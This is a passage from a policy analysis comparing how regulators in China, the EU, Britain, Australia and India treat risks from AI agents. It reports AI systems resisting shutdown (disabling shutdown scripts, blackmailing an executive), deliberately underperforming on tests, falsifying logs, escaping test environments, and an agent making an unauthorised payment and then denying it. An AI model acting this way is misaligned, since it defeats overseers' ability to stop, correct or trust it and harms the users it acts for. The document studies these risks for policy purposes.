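**Political priorities.** Governments may care more about other things. Many of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample have concentrated on securing the benefits of AI, such as computing power, skills and local industry. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada preferred sectoral rules because it prioritised commercialisation. Kolt writes that people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook unlikely disasters, and that conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss dangers that are hard to quantify.

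This explanation fits Korea well, along with the many American documents that do not discuss AI systems pursuing their own goals, but it does not explain the £400 ticket. An unauthorised payment is an ordinary consumer problem that politicians already understand, yet the British assessment does not cover it unless someone commits a crime. The inherited definition of harm better explains that gap.

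Political priorities can also change faster than the rules. AAP's *Cheating deceiving govt pledges to probe AI risks* reports that Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant technology minister, has warned about deceptive AI. He cited an Anthropic test in which an agent blackmailed an executive to avoid a shutdown. But Australia's online safety standard still excludes deception.

The EU adopted the DSA shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act when most chatbots only wrote text, so their drafters could hardly have written detailed rules for agents. But age is not the main problem, because newer rules are not consistently better. The New South Wales framework is better, but India's February 2026 amendments concern synthetic media, and Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 covers almost any AI service but still focuses on illegal content and people's offences.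 Parliament passed that Act when agents were already in wide use, which suggests that drafters can keep inherited categories even when they know about the new technology.

Regulators may leave out autonomous or deceptive acts because they hesitate to require a test that nobody knows how to perform. This was a stronger reason in 2023 than it is now, since OpenAI has cancelled a launch after evaluating a model's deception and use of authority. Legislators have also sometimes acted without good measurements. The DSA, for example, requires companies to assess harm to civic discourse, which still has no agreed measure. The lack of reliable tests therefore probably explains why some requirements are vague better than it explains why a framework omits a risk entirely.

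**Industry pressure.** Companies have an interest in avoiding expensive duties. Experts consulted by Schwab and colleagues said the private sector opposed Chile's AI bill, but so did academics and civil society groups. Some companies now publicly support stronger measures. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined calls for slower development and better safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI also backs international approaches to preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop in its *AI policy window*. Companies that make such statements could still lobby privately, and they may prefer standards they help to write. There is little direct evidence on whether companies kept autonomous action out of content rules.

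Comparing rules from the same government helps separate these explanations. India's voluntary guidelines of November 2025 name loss of control and recommend human approval for critical actions, but its binding content rules of February 2026 do neither. The government's priorities and the available tests cannot have changed much in three months, so the type of rule probably affected which risks were included. Officials may also have found it easier to name those risks in a document that imposed no duties on companies.

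The EU comparison has less of this problem, because the DSA and the AI Act are both binding. The DSA does not name loss of control, while the AI Act's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess it. But the AI Act is newer, and the detailed list of risks is in a voluntary code.

China is the clearest evidence that an inherited content-moderation framework does not fully explain why regulators leave out autonomous or deceptive acts. The committee behind the national standard had mentioned deception and self-replication in its earlier instructions, which were part of the same system for regulating public chatbots, so the framework did not force it to drop those risks.

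## How far have content regulators widened what they examine?

China's content regulators now write about most of the seven risks on the checklist, but they haven't changed the test a company must run before launching a chatbot. TC260, the committee that dropped deception and self-replication from its instructions for chatbot makers, has since named both in guidance. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) helped issue a policy on AI agents that directly addresses unauthorised actions. New rules on companion chatbots do bind companies and go well beyond content, but they exempt the productivity assistants that people trust with files and email.

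### Framework 2.0

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Both work under the CAC, which guided the project, so the framework comes from much the same institutions as the chatbot test. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the framework.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the first edition, a year earlier, had already mentioned severe risks such as help with nuclear and biochemical weapons and, as an extreme scenario, a self-aware AI beyond human control. Version 2.0 covers both in more detail and pairs risks with countermeasures.

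TC260 says that developers train models on such broad data that it may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can add to this knowledge by looking up documents while they answer. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes TC260's warning that extremists could use this knowledge to design, make and use such weapons. One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training. This goes deeper than checking whether a chatbot refuses a question, because it limits what the model knows, but it would not stop a model from looking up the same material later.

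TC260 wrote that AI might one day suddenly become more capable than expected, obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so risk "vying with humanity for control". Its countermeasures for loss of control include human control at critical stages, circuit breakers or "one-click control" for extreme situations, and the ability for developers to roll a model back to an earlier version. A circuit breaker works only if someone notices the problem in time and the system doesn't interfere with the switch, and a deceptive model could make either condition fail.

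China's Framework 2.0 uses "loss of control" both for systems that people cannot stop and for the spread of weapons knowledge, which can happen while a model follows every instruction. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. Counting how often Chinese officials use it would therefore overstate their attention to systems that people cannot stop.

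Framework 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The chatbot test, by contrast, has the same pass marks for weak and powerful models.

### From a framework to a binding test

Framework 2.0 is a non-binding "technical document". Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster. Some evidence supports this. TC260 published a draft list of needed standards four months after the first framework, and some were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks.

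However, the standards that Sheehan and Singer say took effect were about labelling AI-generated content. China's national standard for chatbots is a less encouraging precedent. The government issued it seven months after the first framework mentioned weapons and AI beyond human control, but the standard mentions neither. A framework can evidently include a risk that is left out of the test companies have to pass.

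Other Chinese documents from the same period changed little. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a key standards body's guide to AI emergency response mentioned frontier risks only briefly. The revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements.

### The May 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* shows a much closer interest in what AI systems do than the chatbot standard does. Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

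- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises them
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must stay within what the user authorised. By that principle, the agent that bought a £400 ticket when its user only wanted to compare fares did something wrong, even though nobody committed a crime. Its denial would also conflict with the user's right to know.

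The Opinions do not assign particular actions to the three classes. A company could argue that a user who connects a bank card has authorised every later purchase, including the £400 payment. Later rules would have to settle whether an agent needs approval for every payment or only for those above a certain amount.

Item 8 of the Opinions lists loss of operational control among the risks to guard against, along with data poisoning, privacy leaks and tampering with algorithms. It also calls for research into security tests for agents. Other items propose tools to detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions, and research on how agents identify each other and resolve conflicts. The Opinions name unauthorised action and loss of control, and at least touch on interaction among many agents, but they do not discuss a model that misleads its own developer.

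Item 11 of the Opinions would apply the strictest checks to agents used in sensitive sectors and key industries. The CAC and the relevant sector's regulator would decide which uses to permit, and could require filing, testing and product recalls. Recalls would be a marked change for a content regulator, because they withdraw a faulty product instead of one bad output. For agents used in everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reports to the authorities, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

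Dividing agents by sector could put a very capable agent in the lower tier. An office coding agent might be better at breaking into computers than a hospital's scheduling agent, but the hospital's agent would probably face more checks. The EU's Code of Practice avoids this problem by starting with the model's capabilities. Framework 2.0 partly avoids it too, because intelligence is one of its three grading factors.

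Accounts differ on how binding the Opinions are. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "implementation guidelines", while Geopolitechs writes that sensitive sectors "will face" filing, testing and recalls. The text supports Xinhua's description. Its Chinese title, given in the Sinocism newsletter's bilingual version, means "implementation opinions", whereas the 2023 chatbot rules are "measures" with articles that place duties on companies.

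The Opinions set no penalties and no deadline for companies to comply. Most of their sentences direct officials to study, explore, develop or encourage something. Even the passage on filing and recalls provides for them "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so the power to order a recall must come from other rules. Asked about next steps, a CAC official spoke of improving supporting policies.

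Regulators therefore cannot fine a company under the Opinions alone for an agent that spends money without permission. The document may still affect how officials use their existing powers. The chatbot standard requires protections suited to the risk when a model is used in medicine, finance or automatic control, and an official could now cite the three classes of decision when judging whether those protections are sufficient. The Opinions also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which would create duties more reliably.

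### TC260's plans for agents

In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety, after an autonomous agent called OpenClaw prompted several warnings from Chinese cybersecurity authorities. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises the report. Concordia AI belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it is not wholly independent. The report identifies 11 threats and sorts them by four things an agent does: perceive, plan, remember and act.

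An agent that compares air fares could go wrong at each of four stages, which a tester can check separately. It might read a hidden instruction on a web page, decide that the user would want the cheapest ticket before it sold out, recall a permission the user gave for a different trip, and then pay.

Most of the report concerns near-term problems such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI reads as a sign of some concern about human control.

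TC260 proposes eight new standards and gives priority to six over the next one to two years. They cover, among other things, testing agents, connecting them securely and managing several agents that work together. Concordia AI expects a general security framework to come first. The testing standard would matter more to what regulators examine, since it could make companies test an agent's actions as well as its answers. On this timetable, some of the six could arrive as late as 2028.

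### Framework 3.0

TC260's next large step was to release version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 3.0 includes a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes much closer to the frontier taxonomies than the chatbot standard does. Its entry on behaviour that departs from expectations lists models that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. These behaviours cover three of the checklist's risks: unauthorised action, deception and loss of control. A separate passage covers agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. The framework also covers interaction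 among many agents, though in a section on robots, where the risk is that one machine's failure could spread through a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles.

TC260 adds examples from industry reports. When told to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it, or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of isolated test environments and entered real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety evaluations.

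That last point applies to TC260's own chatbot test, which doesn't check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The committee has now described this weakness in another document but hasn't corrected it in the test.

Version 3.0 is not mandatory either. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls Version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. If they follow it, officials might ask a company about deception during filing, although the standard does not require them to.

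A Chinese test also covers some of these risks. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a new version of its AI Safety Benchmark. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the original version tested content safety, resistance to attack and safety in applications, and the new one adds deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, among other things. The lack of a Chinese test is therefore no longer a good reason to leave these risks out of the filing process, though this benchmark may not be accurate enough for that purpose.

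### New rules that do bind companies

The CAC and four other agencies issued final rules on companion chatbots on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The rules apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction". Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or virtual family member. They need a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses a companion service, and they must provide different modes for different ages.

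These rules cover the chatbot's relationship with the user as well as the content of their messages. A chatbot could send a 15-year-old only polite, lawful messages and still break the ban by acting as a girlfriend or boyfriend. An assessor who sampled individual answers could easily miss that. When a user is in crisis, the company must also act beyond the chatbot's replies, by taking necessary measures to help and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. The December 2025 draft went further, requiring a person to take over the conversation.

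China's content regulator can thus write binding rules about something other than content, and it did so within months of publishing a draft. Australia's codes for companion chatbots are a similar but smaller step. But people already largely agreed that children need protection, much as they did about the abusive images that Grok made. The final Chinese rules also exclude tutoring bots and productivity assistants. This makes sense for rules about emotional attachment, but it leaves out the office agents that handle people's inboxes and files.

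Another binding measure comes from outside the content regime. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they start. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. This early review could cover a model that never reaches the public, which the chatbot standard cannot do. The rules' effect depends heavily on details that officials have yet to work out, including how to assess ethical risk and what skills reviewers need. A committee that approves a plan may also learn nothing about how the finished model behaves.

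### Do quotas and shutdown make catastrophe unrealistic?

China's slow progress towards binding tests may partly reflect a considered view of the risk. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that Americans who fear runaway agents are assuming the agents would have unlimited resources and permissions. In these experts' view, a real agent needs computing power, money and access to other systems, and people can limit all three or switch the agent off.

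This is a strong argument for everyday agents. A card with a £100 limit would have stopped the £400 purchase whatever the agent intended, without anyone having to test the model for deception. The same reasoning appears in Chinese policy advice. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

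The reply is that these limits are mostly software, which an agent may be able to change. TC260 gives examples of limits that failed, in which models disabled a shutdown script or escaped a test environment. Companies also have commercial reasons to raise the limits, because an agent with more permissions can do more work.

Chinese research gives further grounds for doubt. Concordia AI describes a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile in which agents that thought they might be shut down falsified logs and hid errors. Eight of the ten models misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. The researchers designed the tasks so that an agent could finish them only by doing something malicious, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. In a separate study, Fudan University's Yang Min and colleagues found that weaker agents tended to cause harm through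 incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their actions as legitimate. If that pattern holds, people will find it harder to know when to shut agents down as the agents improve.

None of this makes a catastrophe likely, but the sceptics' argument depends on quotas, permissions and shutdown mechanisms working even when an agent has a reason to get around them. A regulator could test this, though the chatbot assessment does not. Even someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely should want that test, because the low estimate depends on the limits working.

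Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference contained his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. One contributor doubts that the reference reflects the concern, common among AI safety researchers, that a model may have learned the wrong goals. A May 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This could be because developers worked hardest on the tests they had to pass, or because they found misuse easier to prevent.

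### A smaller repair in Israel and India

Some regulators have widened what they examine without writing a new framework or test. Israel's money-laundering authority added suspicions that involve AI to what firms already had to report, and India's cyber-emergency team added attacks that involve AI. The firms, the forms and the officials who read them stayed largely the same.

This kind of repair is quick and cheap, and it gives officials evidence from real use that pre-launch tests cannot, but it keeps the limits of the original channel. Neither authority is a content regulator, and both channels exist to catch crimes or attacks, so an agent that bought a ticket by mistake would trigger neither. A firm can report an AI-assisted attack only if it realises that AI was involved, and only after the attack has happened.

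Content regulators could copy the method. China's 2023 rules already require chatbot companies to report illegal content they find. If the CAC also required them to report unauthorised payments and deletions by agents, it would start to learn how often agents exceed their authority well before TC260 finished a standard for testing them.

### Which changes altered a binding test

| Change | Binding on companies? | What it added | Change to China's chatbot test |
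|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | No | Detail on weapons knowledge and loss of control | None |
| Companion rules, in force July 2026 | Yes | Relationships with minors, help for users in crisis | None |
| Ethics review rules, April 2026 | Yes | Review before a project starts | None |
| TC260's agent report, spring 2026 | No | 11 threats and eight proposed standards | None unless new standards follow |
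| Agent Opinions, May 2026 | No, without further rules | Limits on unauthorised action, loss of operational control | None |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No | Deception of evaluators, refusal to shut down, autonomous cyberattacks | None |
| Israeli and Indian reporting triggers | Yes, through existing reporting channels | Suspicions and attacks that involve AI | Not applicable |

The binding changes in China concern children's relationships with chatbots and research ethics. Unauthorised action, deception and loss of control are named only in non-binding documents.

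The CAC and TC260 can plainly see such risks, and Framework 3.0 describes some of them in more detail than California's law does. The claim that content regulators cannot see them holds up better when applied to the test itself, which still measures the share of acceptable answers. TC260's proposed standard for testing agents could change that if the committee finishes it and regulators make it part of the filing process.

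## Is the gap a failure or a sensible division of labour?

A content regulator does not have to examine every AI risk, as long as another body with legal power examines the rest. In the EU, the AI Office can demand evidence about loss of control from the developers of the most advanced models. Britain, Australia and India have institutes that study such risks but cannot compel developers to act. China's regulators have legal power and have described the risks well, but they have not turned that description into a binding test. Leaving these risks out of content law is therefore reasonable in the EU, but much harder to defend elsewhere.

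### The case for leaving content regulators alone

Content rules deal with harms people suffer now. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence about deepfake sexual images of women and girls (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Australia's online safety regulator has driven one "nudify" company out of the country. If its staff dropped that work to study whether a model might resist shutdown, children would lose a protection that works in exchange for an uncertain benefit.

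Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a broader version of this argument to G20 ministers. He said authorities should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. But some behavioural risks are no longer hypothetical. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, cites reports that agents made by American labs carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

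Older regulators are also more likely than new AI bodies to have enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues identified 31 governing bodies created specifically for AI, of which only four have enforcement powers, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. More than half of the older bodies they identified have some enforcement power.

Even informal guidance can be effective when a regulator already has a relationship with the company. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance on AI can expect questions at their next meeting, so the guidance may change what the bank does long before a legislature acts. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on shopping sites in Chile began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency only recommended it. Content regulators have similar relationships with the large platforms, some of which now also run chatbots.

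Judging whether a sexual image is illegal also takes different expertise from judging whether a model deliberately failed a safety test. If Ofcom hired people to do the second job, it would duplicate work at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and compete with it for scarce researchers.

The argument about staff is weaker than the argument about powers. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, and MPs heard in February 2026 that these regulators needed more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises regulation by sector as adaptable, but says many regulators are short of resources, powers and technical knowledge of AI. A regulator in that position has a good reason not to take on the risk of humans losing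 control of AI, but may also struggle with the AI risks it already covers.

### What the frontier taxonomies leave out

Content regimes look poor against a checklist of frontier risks partly because the checklist leaves out the harms those regimes mainly address. Its seven risks do not include child sexual abuse material, sexual imagery made without consent, or emotional dependence on a chatbot. The four documents behind the checklist differ widely in how they treat these harms.

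| Document | Child sexual abuse material | Intimate images without consent | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Included | Included | Included, under AI companions |
| MIT taxonomy | Included | Included | Included, under overreliance |
| EU Code of Practice | Given as an example | Given as an example | No separate entry |
| California SB 53 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

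The two documents that include all three harms impose no duties. Under the EU Code, most abusive imagery would probably not count as a systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A company could treat emotional dependence as a threat to public health, subject to the same condition. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so a model that produced abusive images of thousands of children would not normally pose one.

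A country that replaced its content law with a frontier AI law would expose children to harms that regulators already know how to reduce. This is a strong argument for having both regimes, but it does not justify having only one.

### Does another body hold the power?

In the EU, the AI Office examines risks that content-moderation frameworks leave out, such as loss of control. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let it demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers that refuse can be fined. The Office has also contracted METR, an evaluation organisation, to support its methods for assessing loss of control. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and the AI Office was the only one that could act on what it found.

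The European arrangement still has weak points. The AI Act does not require outside evaluators, and the Code that names loss of control binds only its signatories. The 2026 amendments to the Act removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity, and nobody has yet produced a formal technical standard for these models. A company could also argue, with some support from Recital 118, that an assessment under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is enough. Even so, the officials who enforce the DSA can leave deception to colleagues who have the job and the authority to deal with it.

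*Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finds that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The committee writes that the AI Security Institute (AISI) "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

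AISI and Ofcom do not divide the subject neatly either. When the government renamed the Institute in February 2025, a minister told Parliament that its remit included AI-enabled fraud and child sexual abuse, as well as weapons and cyberattacks, but that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Both bodies therefore work on abusive imagery, and neither can order a developer to fix a deceptive model.

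Other laws cover some of what the Online Safety Act leaves out. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) points out that companies that deploy AI still have duties under consumer protection and data protection law, so the customer whose agent bought a £400 ticket without permission might get the money back. But a refund would not necessarily lead anyone to examine the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses often have less power to prevent the harm.

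The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover another part of the problem. It would require organisations to report serious attacks on essential services within 24 hours, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, officials would quickly learn of the attack, but they might not learn that the developer had seen the same behaviour in testing a month earlier.

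Australia and India are in much the same position as Britain. Each has a safety institute without enforcement powers. The Australian rules that include questions about deception and resistance to shutdown bind only government agencies in New South Wales, and the Indian guidelines that mention loss of control are voluntary. India's cyber-emergency team can require reports of AI-assisted attacks, which covers part of one risk on the checklist. Either country may have further powers under national security law, some of which Schwab and colleagues left out of the scope of their mapping.

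The division-of-labour defence does not fit China, because the same group of institutions runs the chatbot test and writes the guidance on deception and loss of control. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a law does, yet carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. That describes China's position well. The ethics-review rules issued by the industry ministry and other bodies give another authority some control over models that never reach the public, but mainly at the planning stage.

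### Do content rules crowd out other scrutiny?

A more serious criticism is that content rules make scrutiny of frontier AI less likely, either by taking up officials' attention and money or by leading politicians to believe they have already regulated AI. The evidence for this is thin, and some of it supports the opposite conclusion.

The more prominent complaint in Britain is that frontier safety has crowded attention away from everything else. According to SCL, a House of Lords committee concluded in 2024 that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more about near-term risks. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) accuses the current government of systematically overlooking human rights in its approach to AI. Neither complaint proves that attention is a fixed quantity, but together they suggest that content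 rules have not monopolised it in Britain.

According to the Prime Minister's Office, the latest Budget set aside another £500 million for frontier AI tests, cyber defences and the protection of public bodies such as schools and hospitals. The last Spending Review had provided £200 million. Without a breakdown, or a comparison with what Ofcom spends on chatbots, nobody can tell whether funding one kind of work has left the other short of money.

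There is better evidence for the belief that AI is already regulated. At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Breese reports that he argued Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal, so he saw no point in a bill "for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this overstated the law. Copying without a licence exposes a developer to a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban on training.

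Here a minister clearly used existing law as a reason not to write a new one, but that law was copyright, and a content regime played no part. Narayan's position was also less settled than the remark suggests. In a letter of 23 September to the chair of the Commons committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The government's formal reply to the human rights committee, on 20 November, stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter. However, the Open Rights Group complained in a letter dated 1 December that no reply had appeared. The government's reliance on existing regulators could delay a frontier AI law. Ofcom is one of those regulators, but the government's view is about regulators in general.

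A British bill comes closest to a real example of crowding out. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the government was at one time drafting legislation to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body. That bill has not become law, while Parliament has passed new powers over illegal AI content. The sequence fits the crowding-out theory, but ministers may simply have found it easier to legislate against abusive images than against the wishes of large AI companies. The public record described here does not show that one bill displaced the other.

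Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern across their sample. Prohibitions on AI are most common where legislators could build on existing criminal or online safety law, and rarest where no such law existed. Again, this could mean that work on old laws takes up political effort, or only that extending a law is easier than creating one.

The EU is the main counterexample to the claim that content regulation crowds out frontier AI regulation. It has one of the world's most elaborate content regimes, and it passed the AI Act less than two years after the DSA. The United States has neither a comparable federal content regime nor a comprehensive federal AI statute. Two cases cannot disprove crowding out, but they show that a content law need not prevent a frontier law, and that governments without a content law don't necessarily pass a frontier law instead.

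### Repairs and their costs

The quickest repair is to add risks to the existing templates, because the regulator, the forms and the fines are already in place. If Parliament widened the Online Safety Act, for example, Ofcom could require companies to record how often their agents make payments or delete files without permission. This would work well in the case of the £400 ticket, because the risk is easy to describe and the evidence is in the company's own logs.

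It would suit deception much less well. A duty to reduce "deception" or "manipulation" by AI, placed in a law about content, could lead cautious companies to block lawful satire, political campaigning or fiction. Drafters could reduce this risk by tying the duty to the system's conduct towards the people it works for, such as falsely reporting what it has done. Enforcement could also intrude on privacy, since an inspector checking whether an agent misused somebody's inbox may have to read it.

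Regulators could also find themselves working outside their competence. An Ofcom official with no experience of model evaluations might accept a developer's test results at face value, and the developer could then tell customers that the regulator had reviewed its model. That could be worse than an openly acknowledged gap. Adding risks to the list also wouldn't cover a model that its developer uses only internally, because the templates apply to public services.

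Separate duties on developers would reach such models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and the ten gaps it identifies include the lack of legal powers to see models, require safety evidence before release and halt deployment. Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wants a single AI regulator with the "teeth" to enforce its decisions, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

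Such duties would fit the behavioural risks best, but they are the slowest and most expensive fix. Most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether smaller markets can influence them at all. One view is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so a country with stricter rules gets better documents but not a safer model. The opposing view is that the EU Code's measures apply to the model itself, which is costly to customise for each market, so companies that follow the Code in Europe will tend to follow it everywhere. If the second view is right, Britain would gain more by copying European requirements than by inventing its own.

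Compulsion may also lose AISI some goodwill. AISI's work so far has depended on companies' cooperation and on its ability to hire talented researchers, and the Commons committee wants to protect both. One solution would be to leave testing with AISI and give another body the power to enforce. In 2024 the Lords committee also warned about regulatory capture, in which large companies come to shape the rules that bind them. That risk grows when only a few firms have the knowledge needed to write the rules.

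The easiest fix would be to require regulators to share what they find. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues studied require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65 percent expressly do not. They found no body responsible for combining the reports in any of the twenty jurisdictions. Suppose a financial regulator hears about unexplained charges, Ofcom receives complaints about a chatbot that denies making payments, and AISI sees a model conceal a purchase in a test. Each report looks minor on its own, but someone who read all three might notice that they concerned the same model.

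Financial regulation offers a precedent, since some of its rules already require firms to combine incidents and look for common causes. The main drawback of sharing information is that a company may tell AISI less if it expects Ofcom to read the file. India's guidelines therefore propose an incident database that carries no threat of penalty. Sharing also doesn't fill gaps in the evidence being collected or in regulators' powers.

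For Britain, the sensible order is probably to start with information sharing, which would take few resources and show how common the problems are, and then add unauthorised actions to Ofcom's remit when ministers bring agents under the Act. Britain would still need duties on developers, the only one of these measures that would cover a model that deceives its developer before release.

### The Manchester Compact

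The British government has decided to begin with an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that humans must always retain control over AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. The Prime Minister's Office sets out four "guardrails":

- people can direct AI, notice when it goes wrong and intervene
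- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The first of these guardrails addresses loss of control directly and would also cover unauthorised action. It bears on deception because people cannot notice that a system has gone wrong if it hides the fact. No binding British rule on AI services goes this far. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister suggested that the independent experts might even work inside the laboratories.

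Burnham was responding to a letter from AISI, which had written the day before that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI called this belief "highly uncertain". It also reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development.

AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency and hopes to reach agreement at the summit in November 2027. Burnham indicated, when asked about a domestic AI bill, that common international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for legislation, according to Business Quarter. But he accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit.

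There is a good argument for this order. A British law would have limited power over a model trained in California or Hangzhou, while common standards could spare developers a different set of tests in every country. But the G20 is a difficult place to seek them. TechRepublic reported that its ministers had backed an American push to avoid new AI regulators only that September. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that at the United Nations the same month, President Trump promised to resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence" a few hours before Burnham called for global standards. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported on 22 September that Britain itself had not signed a Finland-led declaration on keeping AI under human control.

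Schwab and colleagues argue instead that countries can close many of their domestic gaps before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. Their data suggest that domestic laws would help the negotiations. Negotiators looking for national rules to build on would find few on the most severe risks, and none of the 127 prohibitions in the sample specifies the capability level at which it takes effect. Britain would arrive at the summit with a respected testing institute but no law requiring developers to do what it was asking other countries to accept.

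At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The Compact's principle of transparency would discourage such redactions, but the company decides what to publish until some country turns the principle into law. Britain could make early access for AISI and prompt incident reports conditions of selling a frontier model in the country, and it would not need the G20's agreement.
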